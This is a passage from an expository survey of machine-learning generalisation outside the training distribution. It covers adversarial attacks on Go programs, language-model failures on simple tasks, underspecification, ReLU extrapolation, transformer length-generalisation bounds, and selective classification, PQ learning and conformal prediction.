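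The defences did make attacks harder. Stopping any one fixed adversary took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. They may be right, but nine rounds didn't eliminate even one family of attacks that a human can learn to avoid.

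### Do newer language models generalise, or just get patched?

With language models, it is much harder to say what kind of input caused a failure. Outsiders usually don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell whether a problem was missing from it, rare, or merely less common than other problems.

György and colleagues collect many reports of language models failing on simple tasks. Nezhurina and colleagues found that models failed on word problems that need only simple arithmetic and an understanding of family relationships, such as how many sisters a girl's brother has. McCoy and colleagues found failures in counting, in calculations with one multiplication and one addition, and in shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A program of a few lines could solve any of these once the problem was in a standard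 form.

Some of this evidence is less relevant than the rest. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 succeeded on only 0.6% of a set of travel-planning problems, but an average accuracy that low doesn't show what an accurate model does on unusual inputs. Lin and colleagues (2025) made a more useful comparison. They measured how well a model translates mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. The model was right on 76% of problems from its training distribution and 46% of others. The gap is large, but the model was not close to correct even on familiar problems, where it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

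Experiments on transformers trained specifically for arithmetic give cleaner evidence. György and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Lee and colleagues and by McLeish and colleagues, which made major advances on multi-digit addition or multiplication but never achieved perfect accuracy on numbers longer than those in training. (Other networks, with more structure built in, do extrapolate to thousands of digits.)

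Many of the reports about general-purpose models describe systems that their developers have since replaced. György and colleagues acknowledge that newer models often fix the reported problems, but they doubt that these fixes are general. They describe developers finding a benchmark on which a model does badly, adding training data, retraining, and moving on to the next benchmark. Such a fix could be as local as KataGo's first defence against rings. They also argue that people have always gone on to find similar new problems, citing a 2025 collection by Huckle and Williams of easy problems that language models get wrong.

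György and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that this process is working. Larger models and broader training have produced progress that was hard to imagine a decade ago. Continuing this way might gradually remove the embarrassing mistakes until models are logically coherent for nearly all practical purposes, or might even lead to exact learning. The researchers reply that as models gain more autonomy, even very unlikely mistakes become unacceptable if they could lead to a catastrophe. This is a reason to want exactness, but it doesn't show that the fixes are local.

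The steady supply of new failures is weaker evidence against a general fix than it seems. Even if a new model fails a hundred times less often than its predecessor, people who search hard enough will still find and publish failures. To tell whether a fix is general, researchers would need to search equally hard for new failures in both models and compare how often they succeed. Tseng and colleagues did something close to this in Go by training new adversaries against each defence. A higher score on the old benchmark doesn't show that a fix is general either, because the developer may have trained on similar problems.

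György and colleagues' logic experiment is the best reason in their paper to think that some fixes are general. The network that wrote out its steps reached 99.9% on the answers-first puzzles without training on any of them. Many current language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this may help them in the same way. But the puzzle network learned from traces of a procedure known to be correct, and most questions people ask a language model do not come with such a procedure.

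## What decides how a function behaves beyond its training data?

Price and colleagues' addition models differed only in their random seed, yet some handled far longer carries than others. Training had not ruled out any of the functions they learned, so something other than the task and the training distribution determined which one each model learned. This is inductive bias, and it comes from the network's architecture, starting weights, optimisation algorithm and data format. Networks often extrapolate because this bias is often a good one, but a test on the training distribution can't confirm that it is.

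### Same test score, different functions

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different functions with about the same expected loss on the training distribution. Their simplest example is the standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine this difference but not β or D separately.

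For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so infections double every three and a half days. The predicted peak is 30% of the population infected at once with the first pair and 1.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous. The marks help to predict cancer in the training images, so every well-trained network should use them and fail in the same way when they are missing. When the training procedure is underspecified, networks trained in the same way can fail differently.

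D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on severely distorted versions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
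| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Accuracy varied about 24 times as much across seeds on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Still, all 50 copies shared a drop of 56 points on pixelated images, which is much larger than the differences between them. The seed therefore explains only a small part of the failure. It is also only one of the choices that the data don't determine, and D'Amour and colleagues regard their experiments as a conservative indicator of underspecification.

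The seed can matter much more. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that changing the starting weights or the order of the data did not affect accuracy on the training distribution. Off that distribution, the same changes shifted accuracy by at least 10% in a plurality of the models, and by more than 90% in the most extreme case. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. Every version's judgments correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But when a sentence mentioned a profession, some versions relied much more than others on the share of women who work in it. The correlation between a version's gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

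### Straight lines away from the data

Researchers know the bias of one common type of network, the ReLU network, fairly precisely. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With a single input x, the unit's output is flat on one side of a point and a sloping line on the other. A network with one layer of these units adds up such bent lines, so its output is a chain of straight segments that continues in a straight line forever after the last bend.

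Suppose the target is x², the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the network has a bend every 0.1 and is exactly right at each one. Its largest error on this interval is 0.0025. The last segment, from 0.9 to 1, has a slope of 1.9. If the network has no bends beyond x = 1, it outputs 2.9 at x = 2, where the correct value is 4, and 18.1 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

This argument shows only that the network becomes straight eventually, because it could still bend far outside the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that training makes two-layer ReLU networks straighten quickly in an idealised setting, with infinitely many units, random starting weights of a certain scale and infinitely small gradient steps. Along any ray from the origin, the network's slope approaches a constant, and at distance t it differs from that constant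 by an amount of order 1/t. They also trained ordinary finite networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in these networks' predictions.

Such a network can therefore match a target far from the data only if the target is nearly linear along each ray from the origin. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which bends where an input crosses zero but is linear along every such ray.

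A network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target function is linear. The functions x and |x| agree on all positive inputs, and a network with two ReLU units can compute either one, so positive training inputs alone do not determine the slope for negative inputs. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the idealised setting, the network converges to a linear target everywhere if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. With d input variables, 2d examples are enough if one lies along each of d perpendicular directions and one lies opposite each of those. Errors outside the training range were much larger when they held one variable constant in training or kept some variables negative. They compare such restricted data to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

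Networks built from other units extrapolate differently. Those built from tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh target but not other functions. Two-layer networks that square their inputs extrapolated a quadratic target, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

A designer can also build part of the answer into the architecture. For example, an algorithm can find the shortest distance from a starting point to a town by adding each neighbouring town's shortest distance to the length of the connecting road, then taking the minimum. A ReLU network can approximate the minimum within the training range but still get it wrong outside that range. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that graph neural networks with suitable built-in operations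 could predict well on larger graphs and on edge lengths outside the training range. The data format can help in a similar way, as it did when György and colleagues' network wrote out its reasoning steps. Both methods require the designer to know something about the right procedure in advance.

### When the data determine the rest

Restricting the possible targets to a class of functions can also give a guarantee. Christiansen and colleagues use a class in which any two functions that agree on the support of the training distribution agree everywhere. A function in the class that is right on the support is then right on every input.

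The earlier function g, which returns the numbers 1 to 10 unchanged but gives 3,628,811 for 11, is a polynomial of degree 10. Suppose the class contains only polynomials of degree 9 or less. If two of them fit all ten examples, their difference is zero at ten points. But a nonzero polynomial of degree 9 or less has at most nine zeros, so the two must be the same. "Return n" is therefore the only function in the class that fits, and the answer for 11 must be 11. This answer depends on the degree restriction, and the ten examples can't show whether that restriction is true.

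Differentiable functions that continue in a straight line outside the support also satisfy the condition, but the class of all continuous functions does not.

Netanyahu and colleagues restrict the target in a way that lets familiar parts form new combinations. If the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, then 1.7 is outside the support. But 1.7 = 0.9 + 0.8, where 0.9 is a possible training input and 0.8 is a possible difference between two training inputs. Only the combination is new. They assume that the target can be computed from two lists of numbers, one depending on the training input and the other on the difference, by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The sine function has this form, with two entries in each list:

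sin(0.9 + 0.8) = sin(0.9)cos(0.8) + cos(0.9)sin(0.8).

With only one entry in each list, the target is like a multiplication table. If the first row is 2, 4 and the second row starts with 3, the missing number must be 6. If the 2 were a 0, the known entries would not determine the missing one. With training inputs between 0 and 1, the method can extrapolate no further than −1 and 2, because both parts have to be familiar from the training data.

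Netanyahu and colleagues prove that if the average squared error in training is small enough, the error on the new combinations is at most κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) times the training error. Here κ measures how thinly the training data cover the combinations the method needs, M is a limit on the size of the answers, and σ measures how far the known part of the table is from the problem with the zero. With κ = 3, the smallest value their condition allows, and M = σ, the factor is 585.

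### The price of a small error

Polynomials can amplify errors much more. The argument about ten zeros assumed that both functions fit the data exactly, but real training leaves some error. Among all polynomials of degree at most n that stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, the Chebyshev polynomial Tₙ gets furthest from zero at any point outside it. These polynomials start with T₀(x) = 1 and T₁(x) = x, and continue with

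Tₙ₊₁(x) = 2x·Tₙ(x) − Tₙ₋₁(x).

At x = 2, this gives 1, 2, 7, 26, 97 and so on, up to T₁₀(2) = 262,087. The polynomial 0.001·T₁₀(x) therefore stays within 0.001 of zero on the whole interval but reaches about 262 at x = 2. If the target and the learned function are both polynomials of degree at most 10 and differ by at most 0.001 on the interval, the largest possible error at x = 2 is about 262.

| Degree | Largest error at 1.1 | Largest error at 1.5 | Largest error at 2 |
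|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.0046 | 0.062 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 7.6 | 262 |

For high degrees, each additional degree multiplies the largest error at x by about ζ(x) = x + √(x² − 1), which is 3.73 at x = 2. A lower degree is safer in this respect but may fit the target worse.

A better fit can outweigh the amplification when the function is holomorphic, meaning that it extends to complex numbers and equals its Taylor series near every point where it is defined. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) explains the case of one variable. Polynomials of degree n can approximate such a function on the interval with an error that shrinks like ρ^−n, where ρ depends on how far into the complex plane the function remains holomorphic. The error at x then behaves roughly like (ζ(x)/ρ)^n, which goes to zero as n grows if ζ(x) is less than ρ.

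The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary number i. This makes ρ equal to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, so the guarantee stops at x = √2, or about 1.41, even though the function behaves normally there. Noise in the training answers also grows by a factor of up to about n·ζ(x)^n. To limit this factor, the degree has to grow slowly with the amount of data, which makes the error shrink more slowly.

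Adcock and colleagues' main theorem covers functions of many variables, even infinitely many. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in each variable, and the new inputs can lie anywhere in a larger box, say between −ω and ω. Each variable has a number bᵢ, which is smaller the smoother the target is in that variable, and there is an overall budget ε. For a chosen p between 0 and 1, the theorem requires the bᵢ to decrease fast enough (how fast depends on p) and

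(ζ(ω)^(2/p − 1) − 1) · (b₁ + b₂ + ...) < ε.

With m noiseless training examples, then with high probability the largest error in the box is at most a constant times (m/log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p).

If p = 1/2, for example, the error falls roughly as 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor in front of the sum is 2.8 for a box that extends to 1.1 and 51 for one that extends to 2, so the sum of the bᵢ must be about 18 times smaller for the larger box to keep the product the same.

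This is a bound on worst-case loss, so it holds for any test distribution inside the box, even one entirely outside the support. It assumes the function is holomorphic, which Adcock and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Many problems in physics and engineering satisfy it, but there is little reason to expect that a question about text would. Their theorems also cover only polynomials and specially designed networks that imitate them. In their experiments, an ordinary network that learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing also improved outside its training range as it received more data, though more slowly than inside it, but the theorems do not explain this improvement.

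### How long must the training inputs be?

Transformers have to handle inputs longer than any in their training data, and more data or a larger model may not help. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit additions, could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30-digit additions could add 60-digit numbers, and beyond some point extra examples made little difference.

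Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short program can solve in RASP-L, a programming language that mimics what transformers compute. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for C-RASP, a related language whose programs count symbols. For instance, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance by counting them to confirm that the closing brackets don't outnumber the opening ones at any point and that the totals are equal. On any task that a C-RASP program can solve, an idealised learner answers correctly at every length once its training inputs are long enough, but the proof does not give the required length.

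*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first numerical bounds, for simplified transformers with one or two layers. The proof replaces a long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect. If a transformer responds only to the proportions of a's and b's, a string of six million a's and four million b's has the same effect as six a's and four b's. Two such transformers that agree on the short string must also agree on the long one. For one-layer transformers, part of the bound grows with the sixth power of the number of distinct symbols, so doubling the alphabet multiplies that part by 64.

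Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general, even those with only two layers, or for the corresponding transformers. The proof resembles the one about grid agents but uses equations instead of the halting problem. For any polynomial equation, they construct a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. An algorithm that computed the training length could therefore be used to determine whether any given polynomial equation has such a solution, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

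As with the grid agents, a sufficient training length still exists for any limit on program size. The result is better for fixed-precision transformers, which round every number to one of a finite set of values, as real computers do. Yang and colleagues show that a training length exponential in program size is enough for these transformers, and that some targets require exponential length.

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) prove that if two fixed-precision transformers that receive no explicit information about position agree on every string up to a certain length C, they agree on all strings. The proof tracks the joint state of both transformers as they read the same string. Once this state changes, it never returns to an earlier one, because a transformer does not delete what it has stored. If the two disagree on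 a long string, removing every symbol that left the state unchanged gives a shorter string on which they still disagree, and C is large enough to cover the maximum number of state changes.

In practice, a learner sees only a random sample of strings. Henry and colleagues' bound on its error is inversely proportional to N·a, where N is the number of training strings and a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries. K is the training length, and each try succeeds with probability one divided by the number of symbols. With two symbols and C = 10, a is 1/1,024 for K = 10 and 0.59 for K = 20, so doubling the length cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Henry and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between length and number of strings in transformers trained in the ordinary way and tested on strings five times longer. One task was to detect whether every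 letter of an alphabet had appeared.

For random samples, the guarantee is again about accuracy. It bounds the error rate on uniformly random strings of any greater length. There are about 10^301 two-symbol strings of length 1,000, so even a very small error rate can leave many of them wrong. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic numbers for specific tasks.

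### Does a good record carry over?

None of these theorems covers a large network trained in the usual way on a task with an unknown target. Its users may instead know that the same architecture and training method has worked on many kinds of unfamiliar input. If they treat these kinds as independent random draws, and the method has worked on all 20 kinds tried, they can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 14% of kinds. But this is the usual accuracy argument applied to kinds of input instead of single inputs, and it covers the next kind only if that kind comes from the same source as the first 20.

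D'Amour and colleagues' image tests offer evidence for both sides. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, they found no clear correlation between accuracy on one distortion and accuracy on another, so a seed that did well on pixelated images was not noticeably more likely to do well on blurred ones. With 50 copies, they could have missed a modest correlation. But a larger model trained on much more data beat ResNet-50 on all four distortions and on photographs of objects in unusual settings. Success on one kind of image therefore did predict success on the others when they compared training methods rather than seeds. The larger model may have done better because it had seen more images of these kinds.

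A network that does well on one test set may do worse on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks trained with different random seeds by how often it can be proved that no small change to an input would alter the network's answer. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did best on one test set also did best on another, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

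A method's track record is better evidence if someone knows why the method worked. A ReLU network that had extrapolated well on 20 linear tasks would still fail on a quadratic one. Xu and colleagues' theorem predicts both results because it identifies which targets the bias suits. Henry and colleagues write that a comparable understanding of how training works in general multi-layer models will require new methods. Until then, people who use large transformers on new kinds of input must rely mostly on the models' track record.

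## What can be guaranteed on unfamiliar inputs if the system may decline to answer?

The shortcut that compares only the first four bits of two eight-bit numbers can fail only when those bits match. If it declines to answer in those cases, it skips 4,096 of the 65,536 pairs and is right on all the others. A classifier that may decline is called a selective classifier. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, here 93.75% if all pairs are equally likely. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study how much coverage a classifier has to give up for higher accuracy in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

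It is hard to know which inputs the system should decline. Engineers often let a network decline when its confidence is low, but the confidence may be wrong too. KataGo's confidence typically stayed high until late in the games it lost to the ring attack, so a rule based on low confidence would have triggered too late.

### Never wrong and rarely silent

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, wanted a learned program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and meets two conditions:

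- Reliable: on every input, a "yes" or "no" is right.
- Useful: with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the program says "I don't know" on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.

Reliability is a claim about every input, and a program that always says "I don't know" satisfies it. Usefulness, a PAC-style condition, rules out this trivial solution.

Their learner keeps every candidate function that fits the sample and answers only when all of them agree. If the target is among the candidates, a unanimous answer must be right, even on inputs that D never produces. Suppose the candidates are the comparison rule and the last-four-bits function, and D produces only pairs of numbers below 16, so both candidates fit any sample. The learner declines on the 30,720 pairs where they disagree and is right on the other 34,816, only 256 of which D can produce.

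This can take many more examples than PAC learning. With K candidates, the program declines only if some surviving candidate disagrees with the target. If every survivor has an expected loss of at most ε/K, the total probability of declining is at most ε. Putting ε/K into the PAC formula gives a sufficient sample size of

n ≥ (K/ε)(ln K + ln(1/δ)).

For 100 candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about 92,000 examples. For 2^50 candidates, it is about 4.4 × 10^18, compared with 3,927 in the earlier calculation. Rivest and Sloan kept the lists short by using a teacher who splits the target into small steps, each combining two earlier values with "and" or "or". In their example, the learner works up to the tax authorities' definition of a dependent through steps such as "my child or my parent". The final program might output "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter when all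 the generations in between have died.

Without such a teacher, a reliable learner can need far too many examples. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that no finite sample size is enough for rectangles, and that conjunctions without negations need more than polynomially many examples. For conjunctions, suppose D produces 50-bit strings with exactly 25 ones, all equally likely, and the target is "all 50 bits are 1", so the right answer is always "no". For any string not in the sample, the conjunction that requires just its 25 ones accepts that string and rejects every other string D can produce, so it fits the sample but disagrees with the target on that string. The learner must therefore decline on every unseen string, and D can produce 1.26 × 10^14 strings. Valiant's learner for conjunctions starts from the strictest rule, so it is right here before it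 sees any data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 paper in which Kivinen showed that rectangles require exponentially many examples even under a uniform distribution.

### Looking at the new inputs first

Goldwasser and colleagues allow a few errors, and in return get a guarantee for new inputs from any distribution. They call the model PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the new distribution Q. The learner receives n inputs from P with right answers and n inputs from Q without answers. It returns a function h and a set S of inputs on which to answer. With probability at least 1 − δ over both samples,

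Pr_P[x is not in S] + Pr_Q[x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

P and Q need not overlap, but the target f must be the same for both and belong to a known class C of finite VC dimension. The first term prevents the learner from declining every input. The second term measures errors as a share of all inputs from Q, including those the learner declines. A learner that answers only 1% of inputs from Q can therefore get all of them wrong and still meet a bound of ε = 1%.

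The learner needs inputs from the test distribution Q because if a selective classifier makes even one error in S, the set of inputs it answers, Q could produce only the input it gets wrong. A sample from Q would show that Q concentrates on that input.

For instance, let the inputs be points on a line, with the answer "yes" on some interval and "no" elsewhere. Suppose the sample has "yes" examples from 4.2 to 5.9, and the nearest "no" examples are at 3.8 and 6.3. The answer is in doubt only between 3.8 and 4.2 and between 5.9 and 6.3. A learner that declines to answer in those two gaps makes no errors under any test distribution Q.

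If all 100 training inputs are labelled "no", the "yes" interval could be in any gap between neighbouring training inputs, and a system that declined in every gap would answer almost nothing. The Rejectron algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues uses the new inputs to choose the gaps in which to decline. Suppose ε is 10% and, of 100 new inputs, 40 fall in one gap, 25 in another, and the other 35 are spread out with at most three in any gap.

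1. Fit a function h from C to the training sample. Here h can say "no" everywhere.
2. Among the functions in C that agree with h on every training input, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most new inputs outside the declined region. Here c is an interval around the 40.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, decline wherever they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

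The first round removes 40 inputs and the second removes 25. In the third, the best c covers only three inputs, so the algorithm stops. It declines on 65 of the new inputs and answers "no" on 35. Since the true interval contains no training input, it fits inside one gap, and at most three of the 35 answers are wrong.

The same argument bounds the errors for any class, because the target f is a candidate for c and agrees with h on every training input. If h answered more than a share ε of the new inputs wrongly, f would disagree with h on all of those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

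Refusals under P are rare for another reason. Rejectron never declines a training input, and each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. It therefore declines exactly those inputs on which h disagrees with at least one function from a list of fewer than 1/ε functions in C. Because the declined region has such a simple description and contains none of the n training inputs, learning theory bounds its probability under P by about d/(nε), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of C. A smaller ε means fewer errors but a higher bound on refusals, and the two balance at ε = √(d/n).

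For intervals, where d = 2, the exact theorem with δ = 1% limits refusals to 13% and errors to 26% with 10,000 inputs of each kind. With a million of each, the limits fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. In ordinary learning, where P = Q and the learner answers everything, the error falls much faster, like d/n.

### Why the square root is necessary

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable in general. For every d, there is a class of VC dimension d and a pair of distributions P and Q such that every learner's expected refusal and error rates add up to at least a constant times √(d/n) on some target. This holds even if the learner has unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q.

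A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 special inputs, exactly one of which has the answer "yes". Each has probability 1 in 10,000 under P and 1 in 100 under Q. The rest of P falls on a single ordinary input. A sample of n = 10,000 draws from P misses the "yes" input about 37% of the time. When that happens, the "yes" input could be any of about 37 unseen inputs. Answering "no" on all of them gives an error rate of 1% under Q, and declining on all of them means declining about 0.37% of the time under P. Both rates are far above 1/n, which is 0.01%.

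The target may also differ from every function in C. If the best function in C has an error rate of up to η under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its refusal rate under P and its error rate under Q both stay below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this bound is about 3.5%.

### How often it declines on Q

The definition limits refusals under P, so a PQ learner may decline on most of Q. The general bound is

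Pr_Q[x is not in S] ≤ Pr_P[x is not in S] + TV(P, Q),

where the total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set. If the supports are disjoint, this distance is 1, and the bound allows the learner to decline on all of Q.

How often the learner must decline depends on C. Let P produce pairs of numbers below 16, and let Q produce the other 65,280 pairs, all equally likely. If C contains only the comparison rule and the last-four-bits function, the learner can decline on the 30,720 pairs where they disagree, or 47% of Q, and be right on the rest. If C contains every function on the 65,536 pairs, the correct answers on Q may be random, each decided by a fair coin flip. On average, the learner then gets half the pairs it answers wrong, so it must decline on at least 98% of Q to keep its expected error over all of Q at 1%.

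A better bound holds where P and Q overlap. When inputs are at most 50 times as likely under Q as under P, the system refuses them at most 50 times as often under Q as under P.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of their approach, which lacks the theorem's guarantee, on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters and a second model to tell training inputs from new ones. The system declined to classify inputs that looked new. In one test, half of the new inputs were capitals, and in the other, half were nearly identical copies of a few letters that the classifier got wrong. With suitable settings, the system had low error in both tests and declined few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network whose rule for declining is set without the new inputs, had 0.8% error on the inputs it answered in the test with capitals but got the copied letters wrong.

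Refusals can also be harmful. If a face classifier's training data contain mostly light-skinned people, it may decline to classify dark-skinned people more often. Goldwasser and colleagues advise collecting more diverse data in such cases, or not using machine learning.

When each input needs an immediate answer, the system can't wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of random inputs into which an adversary inserts others. The learner sees the right answer after each step, and refusals on inserted inputs don't count against it. If it knows the distribution of the random inputs, its total errors plus its refusals on random inputs grow only like d² log T over T steps, where d is the VC dimension of the class of rules being learned. This holds however many inputs the adversary inserts. If the learner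 can't refuse, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes even for threshold rules on a line.

### Rejecting a whole distribution

Step 2 of Rejectron searches C for the best-fitting function, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, instead let the learner reject Q as a whole. From the same two kinds of sample, it either rejects or returns a function h. With high probability, two conditions hold:

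- If it accepts, h has an error of at most ε under Q.
- If Q = P, it accepts.

The definition allows the learner to reject any Q that differs from P, however slightly. But testing whether two high-dimensional distributions are equal can take exponentially many samples, so efficient learners test only for differences that matter for functions in the class.

For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, the training data may determine the boundary up to a small angle. The correct answer is then in doubt only for inputs in a thin wedge around the boundary, and the learner accepts if few inputs from Q fall there. A more general method compares the moments of P and Q, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates. It works when polynomials approximate the functions in the class well enough. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its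 average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on average under P are also close under Q.

These algorithms assume a convenient P, such as a Gaussian, and nothing about Q. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some assumption about P is probably necessary. It converts any efficient testable learner for arbitrary P into an efficient PQ learner. The conversion uses each rejection to help distinguish P from Q, splits the inputs into regions, and declines in regions where almost all inputs come from Q. An efficient PQ learner for linear classifiers would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, so an efficient testable learner would too. The paper also gives an efficient PQ learner for linear classifiers that avoids this obstacle by asking for the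 correct labels of inputs it chooses, before it sees any inputs from Q.

Klivans and colleagues prove that if no function in the class is perfect under both distributions, the guarantee must include the joint error λ, the lowest total error under P and Q that any single function in the class achieves. When the system accepts, its error is then guaranteed to be near the best the class allows, which may still be large.

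Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the approach to networks with numerical outputs. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and suitably bounded training inputs, their algorithm runs in polynomial time. For a broader class of deeper networks, the running time is exponential, and each extra layer roughly doubles the exponent. They also assume some limit on the size of the correct outputs under Q, and prove that this assumption is necessary. The guarantee covers the function their algorithm fits with polynomial methods, not a network already trained by gradient descent.

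The earlier guarantees were also weaker than those of ordinary learning when there is no shift. They allowed an error of λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any function in the class under P. If P and Q are the same, including their answers, λ is twice opt, so if the best function in the class errs 5% of the time, the guarantee allows an error of 15% plus ε. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) replaces the first condition with shift multiaccuracy, which requires that, for every function g in the class, the rate at which h and g disagree under Q is at most g's error rate under P plus ε.

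Applying this to the function g* that achieves λ removes the extra term. If h is wrong on an input from Q, either h disagrees with g* or g* is also wrong. The first happens with probability at most err_P(g*) + ε and the second with probability err_Q(g*), so h is wrong with probability at most λ + ε. The guarantee in the example falls from 15% to 10%. Stavropoulos also shows how to turn an efficient learner that meets the new, stronger condition into an efficient ordinary learner with error close to 5%. The known hardness results for ordinary learning with imperfect classes therefore also apply to the stronger condition.

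### Returning several answers

Conformal prediction, a widely used statistical method, returns a set of possible answers instead of declining, though a set that contains every possible answer is as uninformative as a refusal. The engineer sets aside n examples that the model did not train on and scores each by how badly the right answer fits the model's output. For 95% coverage, the cutoff is the score at rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The set for a new input contains every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the n examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, apart from ties. The set therefore contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, whatever the model and the distribution.

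This is marginal coverage, an average over inputs. Suppose the score is 0 for the answer that the first-four-bits shortcut gives and 1 for the other answer, and that calibration uses 999 uniformly random pairs. About 970 of the scores are 0, so the cutoff, which is the 950th smallest score, is almost certainly 0. Each set then contains only the shortcut's answer. Coverage is 97.1% over all pairs, but 53.1% over pairs whose first four bits match, and zero on the pair 16 and 17.

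Conditional coverage would require the prediction set to contain the correct answer with 95% probability at each input. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution when inputs vary continuously. If the answers are real numbers, any method with this guarantee must produce prediction sets of infinite expected length at almost every input.

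The proof again uses two targets that a sample cannot distinguish. Suppose a method includes some answer y less than 95% of the time, by a fixed margin, throughout a region of positive probability. Some part of this region is so small that n training examples will almost certainly miss it. If the right answer there is changed to y, the method almost always receives the same sample as before, so it still includes y too rarely even though y is now right. To avoid this, the method must include every possible y with probability at least 95% at almost every input.

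Conformal prediction, PQ learning and testable learning limit the probability of error under some distribution, but any single answer can still be wrong. To keep that limit, conformal prediction may return larger sets, PQ learning may refuse some inputs, and testable learning may reject the whole distribution. Rivest and Sloan's learner is right on every input it answers, but only if the target is among its candidates.

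An engineer who knows which inputs are risky can calibrate on them separately. For pairs whose first four bits match, the shortcut is wrong 46.9% of the time, so the cutoff for 95% coverage is 1 and every set contains both answers. The method then gives no information on those 4,096 pairs, like the shortcut that declines to answer them.

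## Can a learner be trained to be right on every input, and is that the right goal?

Most of the guarantees so far concern learners that wait for random examples. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) and *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Dana Angluin studied learners that put questions to a teacher and must end up with the target function itself. This is exact learning, in which success means a right answer on every input. The learner may ask two kinds of question:

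- A membership query names one input and asks for its right answer.
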